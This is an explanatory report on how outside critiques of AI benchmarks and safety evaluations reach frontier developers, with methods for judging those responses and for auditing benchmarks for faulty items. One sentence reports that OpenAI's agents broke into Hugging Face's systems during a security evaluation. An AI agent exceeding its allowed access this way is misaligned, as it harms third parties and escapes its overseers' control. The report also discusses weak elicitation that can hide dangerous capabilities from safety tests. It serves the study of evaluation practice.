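# How outside critiques of AI evaluations reach frontier developers

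## Evaluations, their outside critics and the routes between them

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model or system can do, how safely it behaves and what risks it carries. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues include sets of exam-like tasks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and risk assessments for single fields such as cybersecurity. The most closely watched evaluations are those of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that these companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and which results the public sees. Outside critics, meaning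 people and organizations not employed by the developer, publish objections to how the testing works. Developers have acted on only some of these objections.

### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is the easiest kind of evaluation to follow from start to finish. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. One well-known benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, uses it as the running example in its guide *Why benchmarking is hard*. The leading models now do so well on GPQA that Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls it saturated, but it is still a good case to learn from because it is simple.

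The task is a single question with its four options. The harness, the software around the model, puts that question into a prompt template. One common template tells the model to think step by step and to finish with a line containing only the word "Answer" and a letter. The harness sends the prompt to the model and collects the response. A grader, here a few lines of pattern-matching code, picks out the letter and compares it with the answer key. A match earns one point and anything else earns none. The harness then averages the points across all questions, so a model with 150 correct answers scores 75.8%.

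Even here, testers have to choose how to implement the test, but for a simple multiple-choice benchmark that choice does little harm. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that no two used the same template, and that their default temperatures (the setting for how random the model's word choices are) ranged from 0 to 1. When it ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, under different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about twelve questions. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Developers' published scores on this test also match independent runs.

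When the model has to act, for instance by repairing software, the harness (also called a "scaffold") also supplies the tools the model can call, feeds the results back to it and, as *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) explains, trims the conversation when it grows too long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points, according to monitoring results that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 66.5 to 73.1 on general tasks, depending on which of seven harnesses ran it.

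*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many combinations of model and harness, and found that the spread between models was about five times as large as the spread between harnesses. Many reported harness gaps also rest on single runs, a weakness that *What Does a Harness Buy?* stresses. A harness is therefore unlikely to make a weak model look like a leading one, but it can easily reverse the order of two close rivals, which launch announcements tend to compare.

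### What developers do with the results

A developer usually publishes its results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its properties and risks. The older term "model card" is still in use. System cards set out the developer's tests and often cite benchmarks and findings from third parties. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) liken them to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and someone else should check. They also found that some cards name the outside evaluators who took part while others mention them only in general terms, and that details of method are often missing.

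Developers use evaluation results in advertising. Customers take a high score on a familiar benchmark as a sign that a model is worth paying for, so developers have a reason to choose the most flattering numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that selective reporting by commercial developers distorted the comparison on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers.

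The other use is to decide whether a model is safe to release, and under what protections. Much pre-deployment testing, whether by the developer or by outsiders with early access, serves this purpose. Developers write policies that tie particular results to particular safeguards. In its policy as it stood in 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than a stated level of protection, and to publish key evaluation material with sensitive details removed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the policy 90% for sharing results with the relevant parties but only 50% for replication, because it did not require a third party to repeat the tests.

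Developers want high scores when they use evaluations to advertise a model, but a low score is more convenient when the evaluation tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because it removes an obstacle to release. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest, in which the same company competes on capability and speed while judging whether its own product is too risky to release.

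### What critics object to

The simplest objection to an evaluation is that it contains item errors, which are defects in single tasks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked nine widely used benchmarks for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and found invalid questions in two mathematics benchmarks that an earlier team had already cleaned. In coding benchmarks, the equivalent defect is a test that rejects a correct solution. Item errors affect scores most on small benchmarks. If GPQA-Diamond had ten wrong answer keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 95%.

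Grading and harness faults can occur even when the tasks themselves are sound. A grader may mark a right answer wrong because the model wrote it in an unexpected format. A harness may also connect badly to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Technical failures can also affect results. When Epoch AI tested companies that host open models, it counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, and some hosts' scores dropped substantially although they all ran the same model. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

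Another complaint is that evaluation results are reported without statistical analysis. Even if the scores are correct, readers can't tell whether a three-point difference is more than luck. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, and only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The same review is the main evidence on weak construct validity, the failure of a test to measure the ability it is said to measure. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a little under half of the benchmarks came with no argument or evidence about their construct validity. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, causes a related problem because a model that remembers the answers can score well without the ability. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares two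 students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one by having seen the answer key. The score alone does not distinguish them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the paper in which Bean and colleagues published their review, advises benchmark authors to test for contamination and to hold some tasks back from publication. Even if some tasks are held back, a model with web access may find the benchmark's answers online during the test.

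Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through good prompts, suitable tools, the right settings and enough time. Poor elicitation yields a score below the model's real ability. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and a generic one on tau-bench, a benchmark in which a second model plays the user. Developers have a strong incentive to correct such a mistake on a leaderboard, where a low score hurts them, but a much weaker one in a safety test, where the mistake makes a dangerous ability look absent. Brundage and colleagues note more generally that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation sets only a lower bound on the harm a system could do.

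Incomplete reporting makes all the other faults harder to find. If a developer publishes one number without describing the harness or the effort spent on elicitation, outsiders cannot interpret it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that results should be published for each task, because other validity problems get worse without them. An outsider who has only the average will struggle to trace an odd result to a faulty question.

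Real critiques usually mix several of these. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models could automate AI research. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey about use of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected to the survey's small sample and to the framing and coarseness of its questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The small sample is a statistical weakness, while the framing is closer to a problem of construct validity, which a larger sample would not fix.

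### Who the critics are

Academics produce much of the published work on benchmark errors and validity. They are rewarded for publishing and building a reputation, and finding a fault in a famous benchmark makes a good paper. However, many depend on models and computing that companies control. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that this dependence quietly pressures researchers to avoid findings that might lose them future access.

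Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI depend on their credibility, which gives them a reason to be exacting. They also need resources, such as model access and credits, from developers and other companies. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its evaluations but has received access and tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI disclosed a similar arrangement for its trial of model hosts. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to those hosts, sponsored the credits, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.

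Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), want evidence for policy and national security. Both have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The developers took part voluntarily, so an institute that wants to see the next model has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

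Commercial firms have the most direct financial interest. Scale AI, whose main business is supplying data to AI developers, also builds benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, made with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In early 2025 the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator. The company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* presented the deal as a testing service open to model builders of any size. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator inside the company in 2026 and pays for the work, although the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in such a position should have other significant business with the lab.

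A critic can have any of these interests and still be right. If a critic reports an error in an answer key, anyone with the relevant knowledge can check it. The critic's interests matter more when readers have to rely on the critic's judgement, as when an evaluator with confidential access declares a set of safeguards adequate.

### The routes a critique can take

A critique can reach a developer's practice by six main routes.

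- Critics can take errors to the benchmark maintainer, the team that publishes the benchmark and can issue a corrected version for developers to run.
- Government institutes can apply a critic's method in their own tests of unreleased models and pass the results to the developer before launch.
- Programmers can build better practice into shared evaluation software such as Inspect, on which Epoch AI runs its own evaluations, so that other users of the software pick it up with little effort.
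- Standards bodies and legislators can turn a critique into a requirement, as Illinois did in July 2026 with a law that, Kalkar and colleagues report, obliges large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028.
- Critics can work directly with a developer's staff, as METR (2026) did in its review of the Anthropic risk report, which it expected the company to revise along the lines they had discussed.
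- Critics can apply public pressure through the press and open letters, such as the one from March 2024 in which, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), over 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for independent evaluators.

The routes often combine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, under what Kalkar and colleagues call mounting public and political pressure. OpenAI then signed a White House accord that included independent assessment of its safety controls, and it cited that commitment when it announced its programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Joint work with staff followed. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our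 first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Within days, researchers complained in the press that the access fell far short of what the company had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

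## How to judge whether a critique changed a developer's practice

Public pressure was only one of several possible reasons OpenAI let outside assessors in, and how much access they had is disputed. In a case like this, how much the developer's practice changed and whether the critique caused the change are separate questions, because a developer can openly credit a critic for a trivial correction or make a large change for its own reasons.

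To judge whether a critique changed a developer's practice, an investigator needs to know when the developer learned of the critique and exactly what the critic asked for, and needs evidence of the developer's practice before and after that date. For a frontier developer, this evidence is usually two system cards, one published before the date and one after.

### Grading the change

Four grades cover most responses, in rising order of consequence.

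- Acknowledgement: the developer confirms the problem or answers the critic, but changes nothing else.
- Reporting change: the developer presents its results differently, for instance by adding error bars, describing the harness or dropping a benchmark from its launch announcement.
- Testing change: the developer runs a different test, for instance by switching to a corrected benchmark, putting more effort into elicitation or letting an outsider repeat the work.
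- Decision change: the developer delays a model, withdraws it or adds safeguards that it had not planned.

Developers do not have to go through these grades in order. A company may quietly repair its harness without admitting a fault, so each case gets the highest grade the evidence supports. A promised change does not count as a change until the developer makes it. For example, when METR expected Anthropic to revise its risk report, Anthropic's response was at most an acknowledgement until a revised report appeared.

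A case from autumn 2026 shows how the grading works, although it concerns benchmark maintainers rather than a developer. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) described three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. The most damaging one affected an airline customer-service test. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending the conversation. As a result, HAL graded only 51% of this agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest under the benchmark's own rule, the 13-point gap between this agent and a specialised one disappeared.

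Liu reported the three errors on September 3. Within five weeks, the maintainers had reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard, including one that marks the affected scores as a lower bound. They did not change the scores. Liu's report almost certainly caused this reporting change, since the maintainers replied to Liu directly and their notes describe the same errors. Liu also reported faults to the maintainers of two related benchmarks, but neither group had replied by November 3.

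### Grading attribution

A citation is the most direct evidence that a critique caused a change. If a developer names the critique in a system card as the reason for the change, the link is hard to dispute, though the developer might be crediting a respected critic for something it had already planned. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that the critique had no effect, because a developer can act on a critique without mentioning it.

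If the critic asked for something specific, a close match between the request and the developer's change can be evidence of influence even when the developer doesn't cite the critique. A developer that removes exactly the fourteen tasks on a critic's list has probably read the list. A match is weaker evidence when the critic asked only for more transparency, because almost any new disclosure will fit that request and many other people will have made it.

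Timing can rule out a critique's influence more easily than it can confirm it. A change made before the developer knew of the critique must have another cause. Developers often learn of a critique before it is published, since many critics warn the company privately first. A change that comes only days after the first warning may already have been in preparation.

It also helps to look at developers that the critic did not target. If they made the same change at about the same time, a shared cause such as a new law becomes more likely. But they may have read the critique too, so a similar change elsewhere does not rule out its influence.

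Finally, the developer may have changed its practice for a reason other than the critique. Developers have good reason to drop a saturated benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond whether or not anyone has found wrong answers in it. They may also stop reporting a benchmark because a rival is ahead on it. And some developers audit benchmarks themselves, as OpenAI has done, so staff may already know of an error when an outsider reports it.

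The case for attributing a change to a critique can be strong, moderate or weak. It is strong when no other motive explains the change equally well and either the developer names the critique as a reason or a comparison with other developers points to it. It is moderate when the change matches a specific recommendation and the timing fits, but the developer doesn't credit the critique or had another plausible motive. It is weak when only the timing fits, or when another motive would have been enough by itself to produce the change.

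Twitter's image cropping offers moderate evidence that an outside critique changed a developer's practice. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a photo to show in previews. Outside researchers and the company's own team both confirmed that it favoured white faces, and Twitter stopped using it for most previews. Twitter changed its decision in line with the outside findings, but its own team's result might have led to the change anyway.

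### The face-analysis audits

The best comparison of companies that faced a public critique with companies that did not comes from face analysis, and it is several years old. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, labeled faces as male or female. They built a new set of photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, that was much more balanced by gender and skin tone than earlier sets. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported error rates of no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as about 35% for darker-skinned women.

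They sent the paper to the three companies on December 19, 2017, with the company names removed. The names became public in February 2018, when the New York Times covered the study.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 to find out what the companies had done. They used the same photographs, which had not been shared with any company in the meantime, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. When a system failed to find a face in a photograph, they left that photograph out of the calculation. The gap in the table is the percentage-point difference in error rate between the best and worst served of four groups: lighter men, lighter women, darker men and darker women.

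| Company | In the 2017 audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, Aug 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, Aug 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | No data | 6.6% | No data | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | No data | 8.7% | No data | 31.4 |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group for which the audit had found the worst results, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so attribution to the audit is strong for these two companies. It is moderate for Megvii because the company appears to have said little about the audit, at least in English.

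The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had run this test on their systems in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Their overall error rates in 2018 were lower than IBM's and Megvii's in 2017. Kairos also knew about the audit and had responded to it publicly, which is partly why Raji and Buolamwini included it. The study covered only five companies, none picked at random, so it cannot prove that the audit caused the improvement.

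It also cannot separate the effect of public naming from that of the private warning. IBM already had results from an updated system when the study was released publicly, so fear of bad publicity may have influenced the company as much as the publicity itself.

An independent retest matters because a developer's own figures can make a problem look almost solved when it isn't. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replication of the audit, but it had counted only the answers in which its system was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

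The companies may also have improved only on what the audit measured. The first paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its system to it. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, partly checked this in October 2019 with photographs of 80 celebrities. On gender, the gap between the best and worst served groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which *Actionable Auditing* had also named by then. Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited on this task, had a gap of 19.1 points. The improvement therefore carried over to new photographs.

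The improvement on gender did not carry over to other tasks. When the same systems estimated age, Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that the audits cover. Task difficulty may explain part of the contrast, since both systems were almost perfect on gender and much less accurate on age. Still, the result suggests checking whether a change in testing goes beyond the problems the critic named. A developer that corrects ten wrong answers a critic found in a benchmark, without looking for others, has done what the critic asked but hardly changed how it tests.

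The largest changes in face analysis were decision changes that came later and are the hardest to attribute. In June 2020 IBM left the market, while Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling face recognition to US police, Amazon for at least a year and Microsoft until federal law regulated it. Campaigners and politicians had cited Gender Shades in their demands, but the announcements followed mass protests over racial equality, which gave the companies a strong separate motive. The timing and motives alone are therefore weak evidence that the audit caused these changes.

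None of this evidence concerns language models, and the method would be hard to apply to them. Raji and Buolamwini could measure the change themselves because the companies sold their systems to outside programmers. But they measured the products, not the companies' evaluation practice. Evidence about that practice comes mainly from the companies, such as a Microsoft blog post describing changes to its testing. Critics of frontier developers can likewise run a released model on a benchmark, but they depend on what the developer chooses to publish for most of what happened in its own tests.

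### What the public record leaves out

A search of preprints found no later study that measures how developers respond to critiques of their AI evaluations, although one may have appeared elsewhere. In related work, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies' public conduct against their promises to the US government, and transparency indexes score what companies disclose. These scores can show that a company is doing better or worse, but not which critic, if any, was responsible. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines how organizations abandon algorithms. Because it starts from abandoned systems, it cannot show how often critiques fail.

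The widest survey covers AI audits in general, including audits of social media platforms and public services. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, law firms and others. They defined impact broadly enough to include press coverage of a neglected harm, but still found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that the effect of academic audits was often unclear.

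Among the academic audits, the observed change was greatest after those that named their targets and drew in the press, activists or regulators. Publicity may well have caused more change, but it also makes change easier to see, because companies usually respond publicly to a newspaper story but not to a private email.

Private advice is therefore probably underrepresented. Birhane and colleagues could say little about the effects of one law firm's audits because the firm markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Similarly, if an evaluator persuades a developer's engineers to fix a harness before launch, outsiders may find no evidence of it. Brundage and colleagues note that even when a system card mentions outside work, the findings sometimes rest on non-public information, so readers cannot easily check how the developer used them.

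Public accounts probably understate a critique's influence in some cases and overstate it in others. A developer has little to gain from announcing that an outsider found its mistake, so some real influence goes unmentioned. A critic who needs funding or a reputation has good reason to announce that a developer listened, and may claim credit for a change that was coming anyway. This is an inference from incentives, and measuring either effect would take a separate study.

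Some critiques never become public. Researchers who probe a company's models may fear losing access, and Adan and colleagues point out that they may also face legal threats. Contracts can also keep finished work from being published. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that non-disclosure agreements and companies' review of reports before publication bias what the public learns from audits. It proposes a registry that would hold the results of every audit, at least in summary.

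Without such a registry, it is safest to start from a list of critiques and look for responses, because a list that starts from changed practices will contain only apparent successes. The list should also record how long each critique has gone unanswered. Birhane and colleagues observe that the effects of academic audits tend to emerge gradually, so two months without a reply is only weak evidence that a developer has ignored a critique. It is much stronger evidence if the developer has since tested several new models in the same way.

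## How to audit a benchmark for errors

A list of faulty benchmark tasks is one of the easiest critiques for a developer to check. Critics produce this list by auditing the benchmark. Reviewers inspect its tasks and decide which contain item errors, then correct or remove those tasks and rescore models on the revised benchmark.

### Choosing the tasks to inspect

Experts can read every question in a small benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond. This is impractical for a benchmark as large as MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so auditors review a sample. They can draw it at random or pick questions that models got wrong.

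Reviewing only the tasks a model failed finds more errors for the same work than reviewing a random sample, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as failures. For the same reason, it overstates the benchmark's error rate. For example, if 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are faulty, a model might fail 45 of them and 190 of the 950 sound ones. An auditor who reviews all 235 failures will find that 19% are faulty, almost four times the true rate of 5%.

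Real audits show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of fifteen older benchmarks to make "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. Faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of the benchmarks. Yet in nine of the fifteen, fewer than one question in ten was faulty.

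Reviewing only the tasks that models failed can also give too low an error rate if the auditor divides the errors found by the size of the whole benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They call their error counts a lower bound because they would have missed any faulty question that every model answered as the benchmark did. To estimate the true rate, an auditor can also review a random sample of the tasks that every model passed, then weight each group's error rate by the group's size.

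### Reviewing and correcting them

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known manual audit, drew 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and had 14 experts review all 5,700. The experts first checked whether each question and its options were clear. They then checked whether exactly one option was correct and whether it matched the answer key, consulting the original source where they could find it. One econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that it did not include. In a logic question, the answer key marked one formula correct and another wrong, although the two differed only in their brackets and meant the same thing.

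Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. The share in their sample was higher, at over 9%, presumably because small subjects with many errors counted as much as large ones. In virology, 57% of the questions they reviewed had errors, most often a wrong answer key. They published the reviewed questions, each marked with its error type, as MMLU-Redux.

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a question is faulty. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three reviewers in five error-prone subjects using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.64 for human sexuality. Settling such disagreements takes another expert or a discussion, and sometimes no answer is clearly right. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited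 nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules, such as tax law. They marked a task as unresolved, rather than writing a new answer key, when the material shown to the model did not support a single answer.

Once reviewers agree that a task contains an error, they can correct or remove it. Vendrow and colleagues corrected the answer if the question was sound and removed the question if it was contradictory or ambiguous. Across the fourteen text benchmarks they audited, they removed 310 questions and corrected the answers to 26. For GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, they removed 26 of the 300 questions in their sample and corrected one.

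Rewriting a flawed question keeps it in the benchmark but can add new errors. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. An automatic checker produced these figures, so experts might have counted differently.

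### Rescoring the models

The cleanest way to measure how an error affected scores is to fix only the faulty part of the benchmark and regrade the models' recorded answers. Xiao and Cai did this for a set of 96 tax questions whose scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as almost 26 million dollars. When they repaired the program, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. This method works for errors in the answer key or the grader, but if the auditor changes a question, the models have to answer it again.

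Auditors also compare rankings before and after the correction, but the changes can look larger than they are. Gema and colleagues report that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to first in virology after they removed the faulty questions. The earlier rank comes from a leaderboard of more than fifty models, however, while the later one compares only ten. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only about 43 sound virology questions remained, so a single answer separated the four leaders from the models in fifth place. An audit is more informative to a developer if it states how many questions separate the models.

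### Using models' answers to find suspect tasks

Auditors can save expert time by using models' results to choose which questions to review. Models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should pass a sound question more often than weak models do. When the strong models fail and the weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* used this idea to flag questions whose results correlated poorly with results on the other questions or with the total score. Experts then confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

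Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, turns the same idea into a curve for each task. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version with four parameters:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here P is the probability that a model gives the answer in the benchmark's key, θ is the model's overall ability, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The four parameters describe the task:

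- b is its difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its lowest and highest values.
- a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve changes around that point.
- c is the floor, the probability for a very weak model, which would be 0.25 for a pure guess among four options.
- d is the ceiling, the probability for an extremely able model.

A sound task has a ceiling (d) near 1, even if it is hard. If the answer key is wrong, strong models tend to agree on the true answer, which the benchmark marks wrong, and the ceiling drops towards 0. Land and Bikel fitted each task twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. When d is 0, the formula becomes c × (1 − σ(a(θ − b))), so the probability of matching the key falls as ability rises. They flagged a task if the falling curve explained the models' answers better than the rising one.

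They applied the method to answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks. They dropped tasks that could not be fitted usefully, such as those on which all the generative models gave the same answer, leaving 19,164. The method flagged 874 of these. Of the flagged tasks, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (meaning that more than one answer was defensible), compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall rate of between 6% and 7%, so looking only at the flagged tasks would greatly overstate how common these problems are. On the same figures, about 550 of some 1,250 mislabelled or subjective tasks went unflagged, so the method is much better at finding some errors quickly than at finding them all.

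These accuracy figures are also uncertain, because no human reviewed all the tasks. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judge each answer key after reading other models' arguments for and against it. If strong models share a misconception, GPT-5.4 may share it. The method also needs many models. With only seven, the proportion of mislabelled tasks among the 100 most suspicious fell from 98% to 71%.

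Some hard questions produce the same falling curve as a wrong answer key, because stronger models choose a tempting wrong option while weaker ones guess. Land and Bikel suspect this explains the six GPQA-Diamond questions they flagged. A flag is therefore a reason for an expert to read the task, but not enough to justify changing its key.

The wrong answer keys an audit finds can also help detect contamination, because a model that agrees with them unusually often may have been trained on the benchmark's answers. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) that agreed with 78% of the keys they had identified as wrong, against 38% for similar models. They caution that the developer may instead have tuned the model too closely to the benchmark.

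### Audits run by AI agents

Auditors can learn little about why a task is faulty from models' answers alone. In agent benchmarks, the cause may be an error in a test script or a missing program. AI agents can open the task's files to look for such causes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), a system that uses agents this way.

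One ABA agent downloads the benchmark and puts each task's instructions, answer, tests and files into a common format. A second agent reads them and looks for faults in the instructions, the software environment or the evaluation. For each fault, it records the supporting files, a severity and a suggested fix. To set the severity, the agent imagines giving five experienced developers only the instructions, and judges whether most would write a solution that passes the tests. A fault is minor if a competent developer could work around it with some effort. It is major if expertise could not supply the missing information, or if the tests check something other than what the task asks for. A task that is clear but difficult counts as sound.

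ABA has a static mode, in which the agent reads only the task and its grading code, and a trajectory mode, in which it also reads records of earlier attempts at the task. Wang and colleagues ran the static mode, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They chose benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model announcements and added others from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The audit cost about $0.60 per task on average. ABA reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks.

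| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | With a major fault | With only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
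| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the high rate in safety and alignment mainly to grading, since many of these benchmarks rely on another model or a detailed rubric to judge answers. A few benchmarks also raise the rate. ABA found major faults in 488 of the 516 tasks it audited from BenchmarkCards, PrefCleanBench and SeCodePLT, and those 488 make up about 30% of the tasks with major faults in this field. When almost every task in a benchmark fails the audit, one shared defect is a more likely cause than hundreds of separate mistakes.

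Error rates also vary widely among the benchmarks that developers often cite. ABA found major faults in 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but in 137 of the 500 questions it audited from Humanity's Last Exam. The overall rate of 25.7% is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for any particular benchmark.

### How far to trust the 25.7%

Wang and colleagues tested ABA against repairs proposed independently by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. The maintainers had proposed changes to 22 tasks. Four of these tasks needed only routine maintenance, and the other 18 contained 21 separate issues. For 14 of the 21 issues, ABA identified the same root cause as the maintainers, a strict recall of 66.7%. Counting partial matches raises recall to 81.0%. ABA made 24 findings on these tasks,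 so its strict precision was 58.3%.

These results are encouraging for the tool but provide little direct evidence about the 25.7%. ABA ran in trajectory mode for this test, with an older model, Opus 4.6. The precision figure covers only tasks that the maintainers had decided to fix, so it can't show how often ABA wrongly flags a sound task. It may also be too low, because a finding that matches none of the fixes may be an error the maintainers overlooked. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on seven other Terminal-Bench 2 tasks by hand, they fully confirmed eight.

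A hand check of the static mode is more relevant. Reviewers confirmed 73% of 56 major findings from twelve widely used benchmarks, or 91% if partly correct findings count. If the same proportions held for every task that ABA flagged, between 19% and 23% of all the tasks would have a major fault. That range is rough, because with only 56 findings the 73% could easily be off by 12 points in either direction. The reviewers also left out the benchmarks from NeurIPS, which include those with the highest rates. But ABA often reported several major faults in the same task, and only one of them has to be real for the task to be faulty.

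ABA also misses faults, particularly in static mode. On Terminal-Bench 2, static mode found major faults in only five tasks, although the maintainers thought 18 needed repair. On benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited in both modes, static mode rated as major only about half of what trajectory mode did. The false alarms and misses offset each other to an unknown degree. Readers can reasonably conclude that serious faults are common in these benchmarks, but the exact figure of 25.7% and the order of the fields in the table are much less certain.

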